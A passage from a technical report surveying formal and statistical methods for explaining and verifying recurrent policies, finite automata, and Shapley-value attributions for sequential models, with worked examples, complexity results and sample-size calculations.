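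The difficulty disappears if the user accepts a small error. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a network's output can reach a threshold, up to a fixed tolerance, is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. The difficulty also disappears for the program that actually runs on a computer, because it has finitely many inputs and states.

### Explaining a decision by history or by hidden state

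In a policy with memory, the user can hold fixed either past observations or units of the hidden state just before the decision. The two choices give different explanations of the same action.

A hypothetical delivery robot sees a green light, drives along a corridor for three steps and turns left at a junction. Its two memory units both store 1 after a green light and 0 after a red one. It turns left if both units are 1.

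| Input parts | Fill-ins | Minimum reason for turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Observations so far | Any observations | {light at step 1} |
| Hidden units at the junction | Any values | {first unit, second unit} |
| Hidden units at the junction | Values that some history produces | {first unit} or {second unit} |

The first explanation shows a user what the robot reacted to, while the other two show an engineer where the robot stored that information. Someone still has to work out what the hidden units mean. Bassan and colleagues' definition of k-step reasons can cover both kinds of explanation if we treat hidden units as extra features of each state.

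Each check of a hidden-state explanation involves only one use of the network, but the checker also has to exclude hidden states that no history produces. The last two rows differ because no real history sets the two units to different values. Deciding whether a hidden state is *feasible*, meaning that some history produces it, is PSPACE-complete at fixed precision and undecidable at unlimited precision, by the same arguments as before. Marzari and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to verifying recurrent policies, because the usual approximations admit hidden states that cannot occur, which leads to false counterexamples.

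The two kinds of explanation can be chained. If certain hidden units force the action, and certain past observations force the values of those units, then the observations force the action. However, requiring exact values can make the explanation far too large. A unit that stores the average of 50 sensor readings keeps its exact value only if all 50 readings stay fixed. It is better to find a range of values for the unit that leaves the action unchanged, then look for observations that keep the unit in that range.

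### Verifying policies with memory

Hosseini and colleagues verify systems of one or more agents whose policies and environment piecewise-linear constraints can describe. They write the required properties in linear temporal logic, for example "the pole's angle always stays below this limit" or "the pendulum eventually points upwards". A property with a bounded horizon reduces to finitely many statements of the form "after i steps, this weighted sum is at most d". An optimisation solver can settle each statement, so verifying such a property is decidable.

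Their fastest method is *bound propagation through time*. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every variable after one step, uses these to compute bounds for the next step, and so on. An example from the paper shows how the bounds can become too loose. A small network reads two inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 at each step and updates one hidden number z, which starts at 0:

z ← max(0, max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2) + z).

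Taken separately, the first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so the method's upper bound on z grows by 1 at each step. The method can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. In fact, the first term never exceeds the second, so z is always 0.

The second method, *recursive mixed-integer encoding*, keeps the relations between variables that simple bounds discard. It expresses each state in terms of the previous one, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit, and a solver then searches for a violation. The method is exact, but the search can take exponential time. The bounds from the first method speed up the search by showing that some ReLUs are always on or always off. In the example, x1 + x2 is never negative, so max(0, x1 + x2) equals x1 + x2.

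The team compared three methods on a simulated moon lander, using a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Each method had to decide whether the lander's tilt was below a limit after a given number of steps. The table gives each method's time in seconds for the strictest limit.

| Steps | Unrolling (Akintunde and colleagues, 2019) | Recursive encoding alone | Recursive encoding with bounds |
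|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | Over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the recursive encoding alone as around an order of magnitude at longer horizons. But their figures for the three tilt limits show a gain of only 3.5 to 4 times at ten steps. Gains of ten times or more occur only within the first three steps, where the bounds are enough to settle the question without the solver. In a separate test with two and four cooperating agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

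### Unlimited runs: lassos and invariants

Two further methods can sometimes settle questions about unlimited runs. One is to find a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state, including the hidden state, without having reached the goal. The system can then repeat the loop forever, which disproves the claim that every run eventually reaches the goal.

As with generated text, an *inductive invariant* can prove safety, but it is now a set of safe states instead of acceptable partial texts. If the set contains every initial state and no step can leave it, the system is safe forever. In the small network above, the set z = 0 is an invariant, and checking a single step exactly proves that z never exceeds 2. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants either by starting with the initial states and adding reachable ones until nothing new appears, or by starting with all states and applying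 the transition rule until only safe ones remain.

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the first k steps | Can refute | Can prove |
| Lasso | Neither | Can refute |
| Invariant | Can prove | Can refute |

All three methods may also end without an answer. For instance, a run with real-valued hidden states can converge to a point without ever exactly repeating a state, so it never forms a lasso.

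The published pseudocode for the lasso search has an error when there are several possible starting states. It reports a lasso as soon as some state is reachable at two different times, even if the two visits belong to different runs. Take a robot that moves one cell to the right each step, starts in cell 1 or cell 2 and has its goal in cell 5. Cell 2 is reachable at the start and after one step, so the pseudocode reports a lasso, although every run reaches the goal. The definition in the paper's text is correct, and one can implement it by requiring a single run to be in the same state at both times. (The counterexample is the report's own.)

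Invariants worked well for one policy that balances a pole on a cart and has two recurrent layers of 16 units. Proving each of four limits on the pole's angle for an unlimited horizon took at most 12 seconds. The results for a policy with a single layer of 32 units are hard to reconcile with each other. The table reports an invariant for the narrowest limit, which should also prove the wider limits, but the search timed out on two of them.

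### Which methods can check an explanation

To use these methods for explanations, one can let the initial states be all those that agree with the actual one on the held features. For reasons that also hold later observations, the encoding needs an extra constraint at each step. (This application is the report's own.)

Greedy deletion removes a part only after the checker confirms that the rest is sufficient, so it needs reliable "yes" answers above all. If the checker returns "unknown", the procedure keeps the part, and the result is still a sufficient reason, though perhaps not a minimal one. This determines what each method is good for:

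- Bound propagation can confirm a reason quickly but cannot refute one, so it gives valid reasons that may be too large.
- The recursive encoding gives both answers for a bounded horizon, so it can find minimal reasons.
- An invariant can confirm a reason for "always safe" over an unlimited horizon.
- A lasso can only refute, so it is useful for finding contrastive sets for "eventually reaches the goal", but it never allows greedy deletion to remove a part.

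A sensible checker runs bound propagation first and calls the solver only if the bounds are inconclusive, as Hosseini and colleagues do for verification. The lander observes five features, so a ten-step run has 50 input parts and greedy deletion makes 50 checks. If each check takes 396 to 553 seconds, as the ten-step queries above did, the explanation still takes about 5.5 to 7.7 hours.

### Estimating how many hidden states lead to a mistake

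Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give up exact answers in exchange for speed. For a given situation, such as a robot with an obstacle in front of it, their method RNN-ProVe estimates the share of feasible hidden states from which the policy chooses a bad action. Computing the exact volume of such hidden states is #P-hard. The method has three steps:

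1. During training, record which hidden states the policy has in each state of the environment.
2. Train a classifier on these records to recognise feasible hidden states.
3. Draw hidden states at random, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to the bad action.

Step 3 needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) accepted samples to estimate a proportion to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, that is 10,368 samples. The total error bound also includes the classifier's error.

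Marzari and Marchesini tested policies that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. They compared RNN-ProVe with random sampling of all hidden states and with an existing exact approach, which they adapted to use the same classifier. RNN-ProVe drew a million hidden states for each estimate and gave error bounds with 99% confidence.

| Grid | Exact approach | RNN-ProVe | All hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
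| 4 × 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0% in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05% in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | No result within 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61% in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

The last column shows how misleading impossible hidden states can be. On the smallest grid, including them raises the apparent rate of bad actions nearly seventeenfold. On the largest grid, the estimate of 0.79% is smaller than its error bound, so the true rate could be zero. The true rate could also be zero in both tasks where two agents push a box together.

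The error bounds are also less secure than they look. The theorem measures error relative to the whole hidden space, but the reported percentages are shares of the accepted states. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted about 11% of the samples. If it were wrong about 1% of the whole space, the share among accepted states could be off by roughly nine percentage points. The classifier's measured error rate may not apply either, because it comes from a held-out validation set, while the method uses the classifier on hidden states drawn at random. Finally, a policy on a grid has only countably many possible histories, so its feasible hidden states are isolated points with no volume. The estimate therefore depends on how wide a region the classifier accepts around them. (These objections are the report's own, and the close agreement with the exact approach does not answer them, since on all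 but the smallest grid that approach relies on the same classifier.)

With these reservations, RNN-ProVe could quickly check probabilistic explanations by fixing some hidden units, sampling the rest and estimating how often the action stays the same. Greedy deletion would then find only a locally minimal set, as with other guarantees over random fill-ins.

### A bounded horizon, an invariant or a probability

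A bounded horizon suits runs with a known maximum length, such as those limited by a robot's battery life. But the explanation may leave out something that matters just after the horizon. Suppose a robot counts its steps and stops after 1,000 if a switch was on at the start. The empty set is a sufficient reason for it to keep moving for the first 1,000 steps, but a reason that also covers the next step must include the switch. A sufficient reason for a longer run is also sufficient for the beginning of that run, so lengthening the horizon never reduces the minimum size.

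An invariant removes this danger, and checking it takes only one step of the system. Invariants are worth trying first when the property is "always safe". But finding one is difficult, and because the problem is undecidable, no search succeeds in every case. If the search fails for a small set of features, one can't tell whether the set is insufficient or the search was too weak. An invariant also proves nothing about a system that differs from the model. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their environments with piecewise-linear ones, so their proofs cover the real dynamics only if the constraints allow for the approximation error.

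A probabilistic guarantee is often the only option for large recurrent policies or environments without a precise model. It is weakest for rare failures. Reducing the sampling error in the earlier example from 0.02 to 0.0001 raises the number of samples from 10,368 to about 415 million. A small risk per decision can also add up to a large risk over a run, just as small differences per token add up over a text. An estimate for single decisions should therefore come with the number of decisions in a typical run, or the user can sample whole runs.

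## Explaining a finite-memory model in place of the system

At fixed precision, a recurrent network is a finite automaton, but it has so many states that its explanations are hard to check. The same check is easy for an automaton with a few hundred states, so some researchers build a small automaton that imitates the network and explain that instead. The resulting explanations are exact for the small automaton, but not necessarily for the network.

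### Sufficient reasons for automata

An algorithm can check whether fixing the symbols at some positions of a string determines if an automaton accepts it by tracking every state the automaton could be in. From each of these states, it follows the transition for the actual symbol at a fixed position and the transitions for all symbols at a free one. The fixed positions are sufficient if the final set contains only accepting states or only rejecting ones. For n positions, m states and k symbols, this takes about n · m · k steps.

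Greedy deletion therefore finds a minimal reason in polynomial time. The smallest change can also be found in polynomial time, by recording the fewest changes that lead to each state. But finding a minimum reason is still NP-complete, by a short reduction constructed for this report. Take a graph with n nodes and an automaton that reads n bits, one per node. The automaton rejects a string if exactly two bits are 0 and an edge joins the two corresponding nodes, and it accepts every other string. It has to remember only its position and where the first 0 was, so about n² states are enough. On the all-ones string, a set of held positions forces acceptance exactly when it contains an endpoint of every edge, and finding the smallest such set is a standard NP-complete problem.

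*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) defines both kinds of explanation for automata and writes Σ for a free position. In one example, the automaton accepts "abcd", "bccc" and several other patterns, but rejects "accc". The minimal reasons for the rejection are acΣΣ and aΣΣc, because no accepted four-letter word starts with "ac", and none starts with "a" and ends with "c". The minimal contrastive sets are {1} and {2, 4}, because changing the first letter can give "bccc" and changing the second and fourth can give "abcd". The minimal hitting sets of these are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, which are the positions fixed by the two minimal reasons, as duality requires.

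### Summing over strings through a few states

Probabilities and importance scores require sums over many strings. A *weighted automaton* assigns a number to each string. It has a start vector α, an end vector β and a square matrix A for each symbol, with one row and one column per state:

f(w1 … wn) = αᵀ · A_w1 · … · A_wn · β.

To add up f over all strings of length n, one can add the symbols' matrices and raise the sum to the nth power. For example, an automaton that outputs 1 for bit strings with an odd number of 1s has two states, "even" and "odd". The matrix for 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the matrix for 1 swaps the states. Every entry of their sum is 1, and every entry of the sum's cube is 4, so four of the eight three-bit strings have an odd number of 1s. For 100-bit strings, 99 multiplications of two-by-two matrices replace about 10^30 runs of the automaton, one per string.

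A *hidden Markov model* generates random strings. At each step it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves to a random next state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The probability of a string is a sum over all the sequences of states that could have produced it, and a weighted automaton can compute this sum. In an ordinary Markov chain, the last symbol is the state.

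According to *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, whether exact conditioning is tractable depends on whether the generator's memory is bounded. If a generator has few states and an automaton can test the constraint, one can sample exactly from the texts that satisfy the constraint by tracking pairs of generator and automaton states. For general generators, the probability totals this requires are #P-hard to compute. The paper also describes the most probable text as easy to find when memory is bounded. This is true if the text reveals the state. In a hidden Markov model, however, many state paths can produce the same text, and finding the most probable text is known to be NP-hard. The usual algorithm finds the most probable path instead.

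### Three kinds of Shapley value

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the input parts in S are known. The *Shapley value* of part i is the average change in v when i becomes known, over all orders in which the n parts could become known:

φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S ranges over the sets that do not contain i.

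The variants differ in how they fill in the unknown parts. Suppose a model reads two bits and outputs the first, and real inputs are always 00 or 11, equally often. The scores for the input 11 are:

| Variant | v(S) | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with reference 00 | Output when the reference supplies the other parts | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional | Average output when a random input supplies the other parts, whatever the values in S | 1/2 | 0 |
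| Conditional | Average output over random inputs that match the values in S | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The conditional variant gives the second bit half the credit, even though the model ignores that bit, because it reveals the first bit. The interventional variant avoids this, but it runs the model on the inputs 01 and 10, which never occur.

Changes in the output can cancel out in these scores, as the odd-or-even automaton shows. On 111 with baseline 000, the first bit to become known changes the output from 0 to 1, the second changes it back to 0, and the third changes it to 1 again. Each position is equally likely to be first, second or third, so each scores (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3.

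On 110 with the same baseline, each of the first two positions contributes +1 when it comes before the other in the ordering and −1 when it comes after, so both score 0 on average. The third position also scores 0 because it already equals its baseline value. Yet changing either 1 changes the output, and the only sufficient reason is the whole string, so a user who reads a score of 0 as "irrelevant" would be wrong about every position.

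When random bits fill in for the unknown ones, the interventional scores for 110 are −1/6 each. The average output is 1/2 while any bit is unknown, so only the last bit to become known changes it. The zeros therefore came from the baseline, not from the automaton.

### Where exact scores take polynomial time

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the three variants across models and input distributions. These are their results for sequential models, together with an earlier one for Markov chains:

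| Model and inputs | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton, Markov chain | P | P | P |
| Weighted automaton, hidden Markov model | P | P | #P-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network, independent inputs | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

(The distribution of inputs does not matter for baseline values.)

The algorithm for interventional values works because the weight of a set S depends only on its size. It moves along the string and, at each position, considers both keeping the symbol and taking the one that the hidden Markov model supplies. It only has to track the automaton's state, the hidden state and the number of symbols kept so far. With ten states of each kind and 100 positions, it stores about 10,000 numbers at a time instead of handling each of the 2^100 sets separately.

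Marzouk and colleagues say they did not optimise the polynomials. Their automaton for the sets S needs on the order of n³ states because it has a separate part for each possible size. A single counter with a different final weight for each size needs only about n² states, which for 200 positions is about 40,000 instead of 8 million. This improvement is original to this report.

A conditional value is harder to compute because it requires dividing by the probability of the known symbols, which changes with S. In a Markov chain, this probability is a product with one factor for each gap between neighbouring known symbols, so the algorithm can divide by each factor as it goes. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proved that conditional values can then be computed in polynomial time. Under a hidden Markov model, a known symbol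 does not determine the hidden state, so the probability does not factor this way. Computing conditional values is then #P-hard, even if the source picks its hidden state once and never changes it.

### Why recurrent ReLU networks are harder

The hardness proof for interventional values uses the fact that the scores for an input x add up to f(x) minus the average output, so if the network rejects x, the sum shows whether it accepts any string of that length. Marzouk and colleagues build a network that accepts exactly the strings within k changes of every string on a given list, and deciding whether such a string exists is NP-hard.

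For baseline values, they use a weighted vote. The network adds up the weights of the positions that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a quota. The actual input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros. A position's score is then positive exactly when its vote can make a difference, and deciding that it never can is coNP-complete. This proof needs large weights. If the weights add up to only a few thousand, an automaton with one state for each running total gives the same verdict, and the scores take polynomial time. (This observation is the report's own.)

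The same vote limits what one can explain about a substitute. A weighted automaton with about 2n states can compute the total, so exact scores for the total are easy. Exact scores for the verdict, "the total reaches the quota", are hard. If a substitute classifies strings by comparing a weighted score with a threshold, the polynomial-time result covers only the score. An ordinary deterministic automaton does not have this problem, because its value is already 0 or 1. (The published automaton for linear models multiplies the weights along the string instead of adding them. Using two copies of each state, so that every path picks up exactly one weight, repairs it.)

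*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the positive results to *tensor trains*, which resemble weighted automata but can use different matrices at each position. Interventional values for tensor trains are also easy to compute in parallel, because many processors can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time, so a chain of 1,000 matrices takes ten rounds. The result covers linear recurrent networks, which have no ReLU.

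They also study feed-forward networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Exact scores are hard to compute even with one hidden layer, but take polynomial time if the width is constant. The time grows like R^W, where W is the width and R bounds the number of matching inputs a unit needs to switch on. With R = 10, this factor is 100,000 at width 5 and 10^50 at width 50.

### Extracting the substitute

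The classic way to learn an automaton from a system that answers questions is an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. Applied to a recurrent network, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each of several prefixes and a column for each of several suffixes. Fill in the network's verdict on each prefix followed by each suffix.
2. Treat prefixes with identical rows as the same state, and read the transitions off the table.
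3. Look for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. If there is one, use it to add rows or columns, and repeat.

Suppose the network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. With the empty string and "1" as suffixes, the row for the empty prefix is "reject, accept" and the row for "1" is "accept, reject". The row for "11" is the same as the first, so two states are enough.

Step 3 is the weak point. If the network gives the right answer on strings of up to 50 bits and rejects everything longer, tests on strings of up to 20 bits will never reveal the difference. Exact comparison is no easier than explaining the network, since deciding whether two of the unique-hard-attention transformers discussed earlier accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete.

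A language model rarely gives two prefixes identical next-token probabilities, so *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) merges prefixes whose probabilities differ by no more than a tolerance. The result can depend on the order of the merges. For example, with a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.54 matches both 0.50 and 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 do not match each other.

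*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider) studies the case where one can observe a system but not query it. The data then contain only examples of what the system does, so they don't rule out any other behavior. An automaton that accepts every string fits any such data, so a learner also needs a criterion for preferring automata that accept less.

The usual substitute for a policy without memory is a decision tree trained on recordings of the policy's states and actions. When the tree controls the system, its mistakes lead to states missing from the recordings. A common remedy is to run the tree, record the actions the original policy would choose in the states that come up, add them to the data and train again. Some methods also give more weight to states where a wrong action would do the most harm. For policies with memory, *Explainable Representation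 of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* combines an automaton that tracks the memory with trees that choose the actions.

A substitute model is not always readable. A weighted automaton with 200 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has two billion weights. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that work on extracting weighted automata assumes, without a formal argument, that they are more transparent than neural networks. Their theorem supports this assumption in one sense, since exact scores are easier to compute for weighted automata.

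Some systems have no small finite-memory substitute. An exact automaton for a unique-hard-attention transformer can need doubly exponentially many states, which makes even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states impractical.

### Which agreement figures to report

A high overall rate of agreement between an automaton and a network is weak evidence that a particular explanation of the automaton also holds for the network. Suppose the two agree on 99.9% of all 20-bit strings, and so disagree on about 1,000. A sufficient reason that fixes 12 bits leaves eight free, so there are 256 ways to fill them in, and the network could disagree with the automaton on nearly all of these. The figure to report is the rate of agreement on that explanation's fill-ins, along with whether the two models agree on the original input. (These calculations are the report's own.)

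The same applies to Shapley values, which depend on mixtures of the actual input and the fill-ins. If two models that output 0 or 1 disagree on at most 1% of the mixtures for every set S, each score can differ between them by up to 0.02. For the odd-or-even automaton on 100 bits with random fill-ins, every score is 0.005 or −0.005, so an error of that size could reverse the sign.

Agreement should also be reported separately for each output and for different string lengths. If a network rejects 98% of strings, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with it 98% of the time. Tests on strings longer than those used for extraction show whether the extracted automaton has captured a rule or only matches the network on short strings. The number of tests determines how low a disagreement rate they can establish. If 3,000 random strings show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is below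 about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for strings drawn in the same way.

A decision tree can match most of a policy's single decisions and still often fail to match a whole run. If its mistakes were independent, a tree that matches 99% of the policy's actions would match a whole run of 100 steps only 37% of the time. The tree may still reach the same goals when its actions differ, so a report should give the agreement on decisions, on whole runs and on outcomes, and state whether the tree or the original policy was choosing the actions.

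Contrastive sets are the easiest explanations to carry over to the original system, because one run of the original shows whether a change that flips the substitute's output also flips the original's. A sufficient reason still has to be checked over all its fill-ins, but the substitute can supply a small candidate. Checking that candidate takes one verifier query on the original system, whereas greedy deletion takes one for every input part.

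## Judging an explanation that comes without a proof

Explanations of large generators and policies usually come from sampling, importance scores or a second trained output, without a proof, so a user has to test them. The strength of the evidence from a test depends on how many fill-ins the user tries and how the user draws them.

### Counting failures

Suppose someone claims that S is a sufficient reason. To test the claim, hold the parts in S, draw the other parts at random, run the system and see whether the target stays the same. Each trial fails with some unknown probability q, so n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is at least 1%, that probability is at most 0.99^n, and pushing it down to 1% takes

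n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

or 459 trials. A set with a failure rate of 1% or more therefore survives 459 trials at most 1% of the time. This is what it means to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Manufacturers use the same formula to decide how many items to inspect. Quality Digest, for example, gives 59 flawless samples as the requirement for 95% confidence in 95% reliability.

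| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

One failure refutes a strict sufficient reason. If the claim is only that the output usually stays the same, the test is still useful after a failure, but it supports a weaker bound. The standard tool is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) describes. One failure in 459 trials supports a failure rate below about 1.4% at 99% confidence, and it takes 662 trials with one failure to restore the 1% bound.

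The tester has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Someone who plans 459 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 662 gives a bad set two chances to pass, so a set with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes about 1.6% of the time. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) also recommends fixing the sample size in advance. The only truly sequential method in its comparison that may be sound needs fewer samples only when the probability is close to 0 or 1, as it is here, but its soundness is still a conjecture.

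Searching for an explanation causes a similar problem. If a search tries 100 sets that each fail 1% of the time, and tests each with 459 fresh trials, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes all of its trials. The tester can either run new trials on the final set or use 917 trials per set, which keeps the total risk below 1%.

Tests can prove one part of a claim outright. To show that S contains nothing superfluous, it is enough to find, for each part of S, one fill-in that changes the output when that part is also free. For a set of 12 tokens, that means 12 counterexamples. Since strict sufficiency is monotone, no smaller set inside S can then be sufficient. (The calculations and arguments in this subsection, apart from the formula, are the report's own.)

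### What a clean test leaves open

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the fill-ins. Suppose a support model replies "Please rephrase your question" to any nonsense and to one clear question. If random tokens replace the words of that question, nearly every test prompt is nonsense, so the empty set passes all 459 trials. With real customer questions as fill-ins, the empty set would fail almost immediately.

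Sampling can also miss rare failures. Suppose 40 bits of the prompt are free, and exactly one of the 2^40 ways to fill them in changes the output, as a secret password might. The chance that 459 trials hit it is about 4 in 10 billion. Finding it with 99% probability would take about 5 trillion trials, or 160 years at a thousand per second. A verifier would have to find that fill-in or report that it could not decide, while sampling gives no sign that it has missed anything.

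If the system is random, each trial needs a new fill-in and a new run. If no trial fails, the result bounds the failure rate averaged over fill-ins and runs, but a particular fill-in could still fail half the time.

An outside auditor who can't run the system has a harder job. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves that the data needed to audit a set of explanations grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of inputs each explanation covers. If a typical explanation applies to one prompt in a million, the auditor needs about a million examples, because most logs contain no second prompt it applies to. An auditor with access to the system can construct such prompts.

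### What a hardness theorem implies about one model

Complexity theorems do not by themselves justify skipping the proof, because they only rule out a fast method that works for every network in a family. A fast method may still exist for the particular network being explained, and the theorems do not estimate how many networks are hard.

There are still good reasons to take the theorems as a warning. *FAME* describes exact methods as intractable even for a trained ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Methods without strict guarantees can also be slow. In the tests in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Anchors, one such method, exceeded a ten-minute limit on a fifth of the film reviews. Accepting a slightly larger reason does not help in the worst case, because approximating the minimum is also hard. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour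 can also build a hard case on purpose, as with the password.

One reason to discount the theorems is that their proofs use specially constructed networks that ordinary training may never produce. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* states that its hardness results do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics. The strongest evidence for discounting the theorems comes from the GridWorld policies, where one exact method found minimum reasons for nearly every run and another for fewer than a third. Both methods faced the same networks and the same worst-case complexity class, so most of the failures came from the method. The greedy rationales for GPT-2 were also close to the minimum wherever the minimum could be computed.

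We think the theorems are a good reason to distrust a product advertised as explaining any network quickly and exactly, but we would still try a solver on a particular network. A timeout shows only that this solver failed on this query, though success on a policy with 16 hidden units is weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters.

### Ways to regain a guarantee

One option is to keep the proof and give up minimality. *FAME* uses abstract interpretation, which tracks bounds on the values in a network instead of the exact values. The sets it returns are provably sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and a separate procedure measures how far they could be from minimal. The paper describes its results as the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

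Another option is to use a model with a simpler structure. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses the sums of small networks described at the start, and proves that its explanations are sufficient for all fill-ins within a fixed distance of the input.

A third is to explain the model's general behaviour instead of one output. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues call explanations of one prediction *local* and explanations averaged over all inputs *global*. Averaging restores monotonicity, as noted earlier. For contrastive sets, let v(S) be the average probability that the output changes when the parts in S vary. If the input parts are independent, averaging also makes v *submodular*, meaning that adding a part to a set raises v by no more than adding the same part to a subset of that set.

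Submodularity gives a guarantee for a simple greedy method, which starts with the empty set and keeps adding the part that raises v most until v reaches the required level δ. (The published pseudocode stops one part too early.) If D is a fixed list of real inputs, the result is larger than the minimum by a factor of at most order ln |D|, where ln |D| is about 6.9 for 1,000 inputs. For sufficient reasons, v is the average probability that the output stays the same, and it is *supermodular*, meaning that a part adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. The greedy method still has a guarantee, but the factor gains an extra term, which becomes large if some part contributes much less alone than it does once all the others are known.

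The paper proves that no bounded approximation is possible in polynomial time for a single prediction unless P equals NP, even if D contains only one input. For sufficient reasons, "bounded" can only mean within a factor that does not grow with n, because returning all n parts is always within a factor of n.

Global explanations suit a policy whose features have fixed meanings, such as speed or distance. We think they suit text less well, because the 17th token of a prompt has no fixed role, neighbouring words are far from independent, and a user who asks why a refund was refused wants to understand one reply. Global reasons are also not unique, and some functions have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n different minimal ones.

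### Training a model to output its reasons

The self-explaining classifiers in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* come from a method called *sufficient subset training*. It gives the network a second output with one number between 0 and 1 per input part, and the parts that score at least 0.5 form the set S. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. The first run computes the prediction and S.
2. The second run keeps the parts in S and replaces the rest.
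3. Training then minimises L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a second run that departs from the first prediction, and the third is the sum of the scores, which keeps S small.

The replacement can be a fixed baseline, random values, or values chosen by an attack that tries to change the output. The table shows the results when testing and training used the same kind of replacement.

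| Task | Replacement | Average share of input in S | S preserved the prediction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Attack | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | Attack | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | Mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| Film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
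| Sentence pairs | Mask token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| Sentence pairs | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

A model trained to explain its own predictions on text produces an explanation in about a thousandth of a second, while methods that explain a finished model take 15 to 161 seconds. On sentence pairs, the best of those methods found words that preserved the prediction in only 49% of cases when the other words were replaced with the mask token, and 45% when they were replaced with random words. Training the self-explaining model takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

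None of this evidence is a proof. The percentages are averages over test inputs, so a user still needs separate trials for the explanation at hand. An attack that finds no counterexample may be too weak to find one.

Two of the results also deserve some suspicion, though these concerns are this report's and not the paper's. The paper reports that when the penalty on size is very weak, S stays at about half the input, an arbitrary half left over from the random starting weights. The sets for random words, at 49.7% and 53.7%, are close to that, so many of their words may be arbitrary too. On handwritten digits, random replacement gave sets of about five of the 784 pixels, which preserved the prediction 99.1% of the time. Five pixels surrounded by noise hardly show a digit, so the network may have learned to use the selected pixels as a code for its own answer, which would satisfy the training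 objective without explaining much.

The method has been applied to sequences, but only to explain one prediction at a time, a horizon of one. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an LSTM that reads the log of a business process, such as a loan application, and predicts the next event. On four logs from banking and IT, the paper reports explanations that were sufficient more often than those from Anchors and much faster to produce, with no loss of predictive performance.

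There appears to be no published version for a whole generated text. We suggest that one could be built by replacing the prompt tokens outside S in the second run, appending the original text, and penalising every position where the original token is no longer the most probable. As shown earlier, one pass checks all T tokens for that fill-in.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models to describe a model's internal features in words, such as "city names". Such a description can be useful, but the trials above cannot test it because it isn't a set of input parts.

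### Ranking the decisions of a policy

For policies, an early method based on tests comes from Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. They ask which decisions matter more than a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. The method borrows from software testing, where tools locate a bug by comparing the program lines that run in passing and failing tests:

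1. Run the policy many times. At each newly visited state, switch to the default action with a fixed probability, and treat that state the same way for the rest of the run.
2. Mark each run as a pass or a fail, for example by whether the reward exceeds a threshold.
3. Score each state by how strongly keeping the policy's own action goes with passing.

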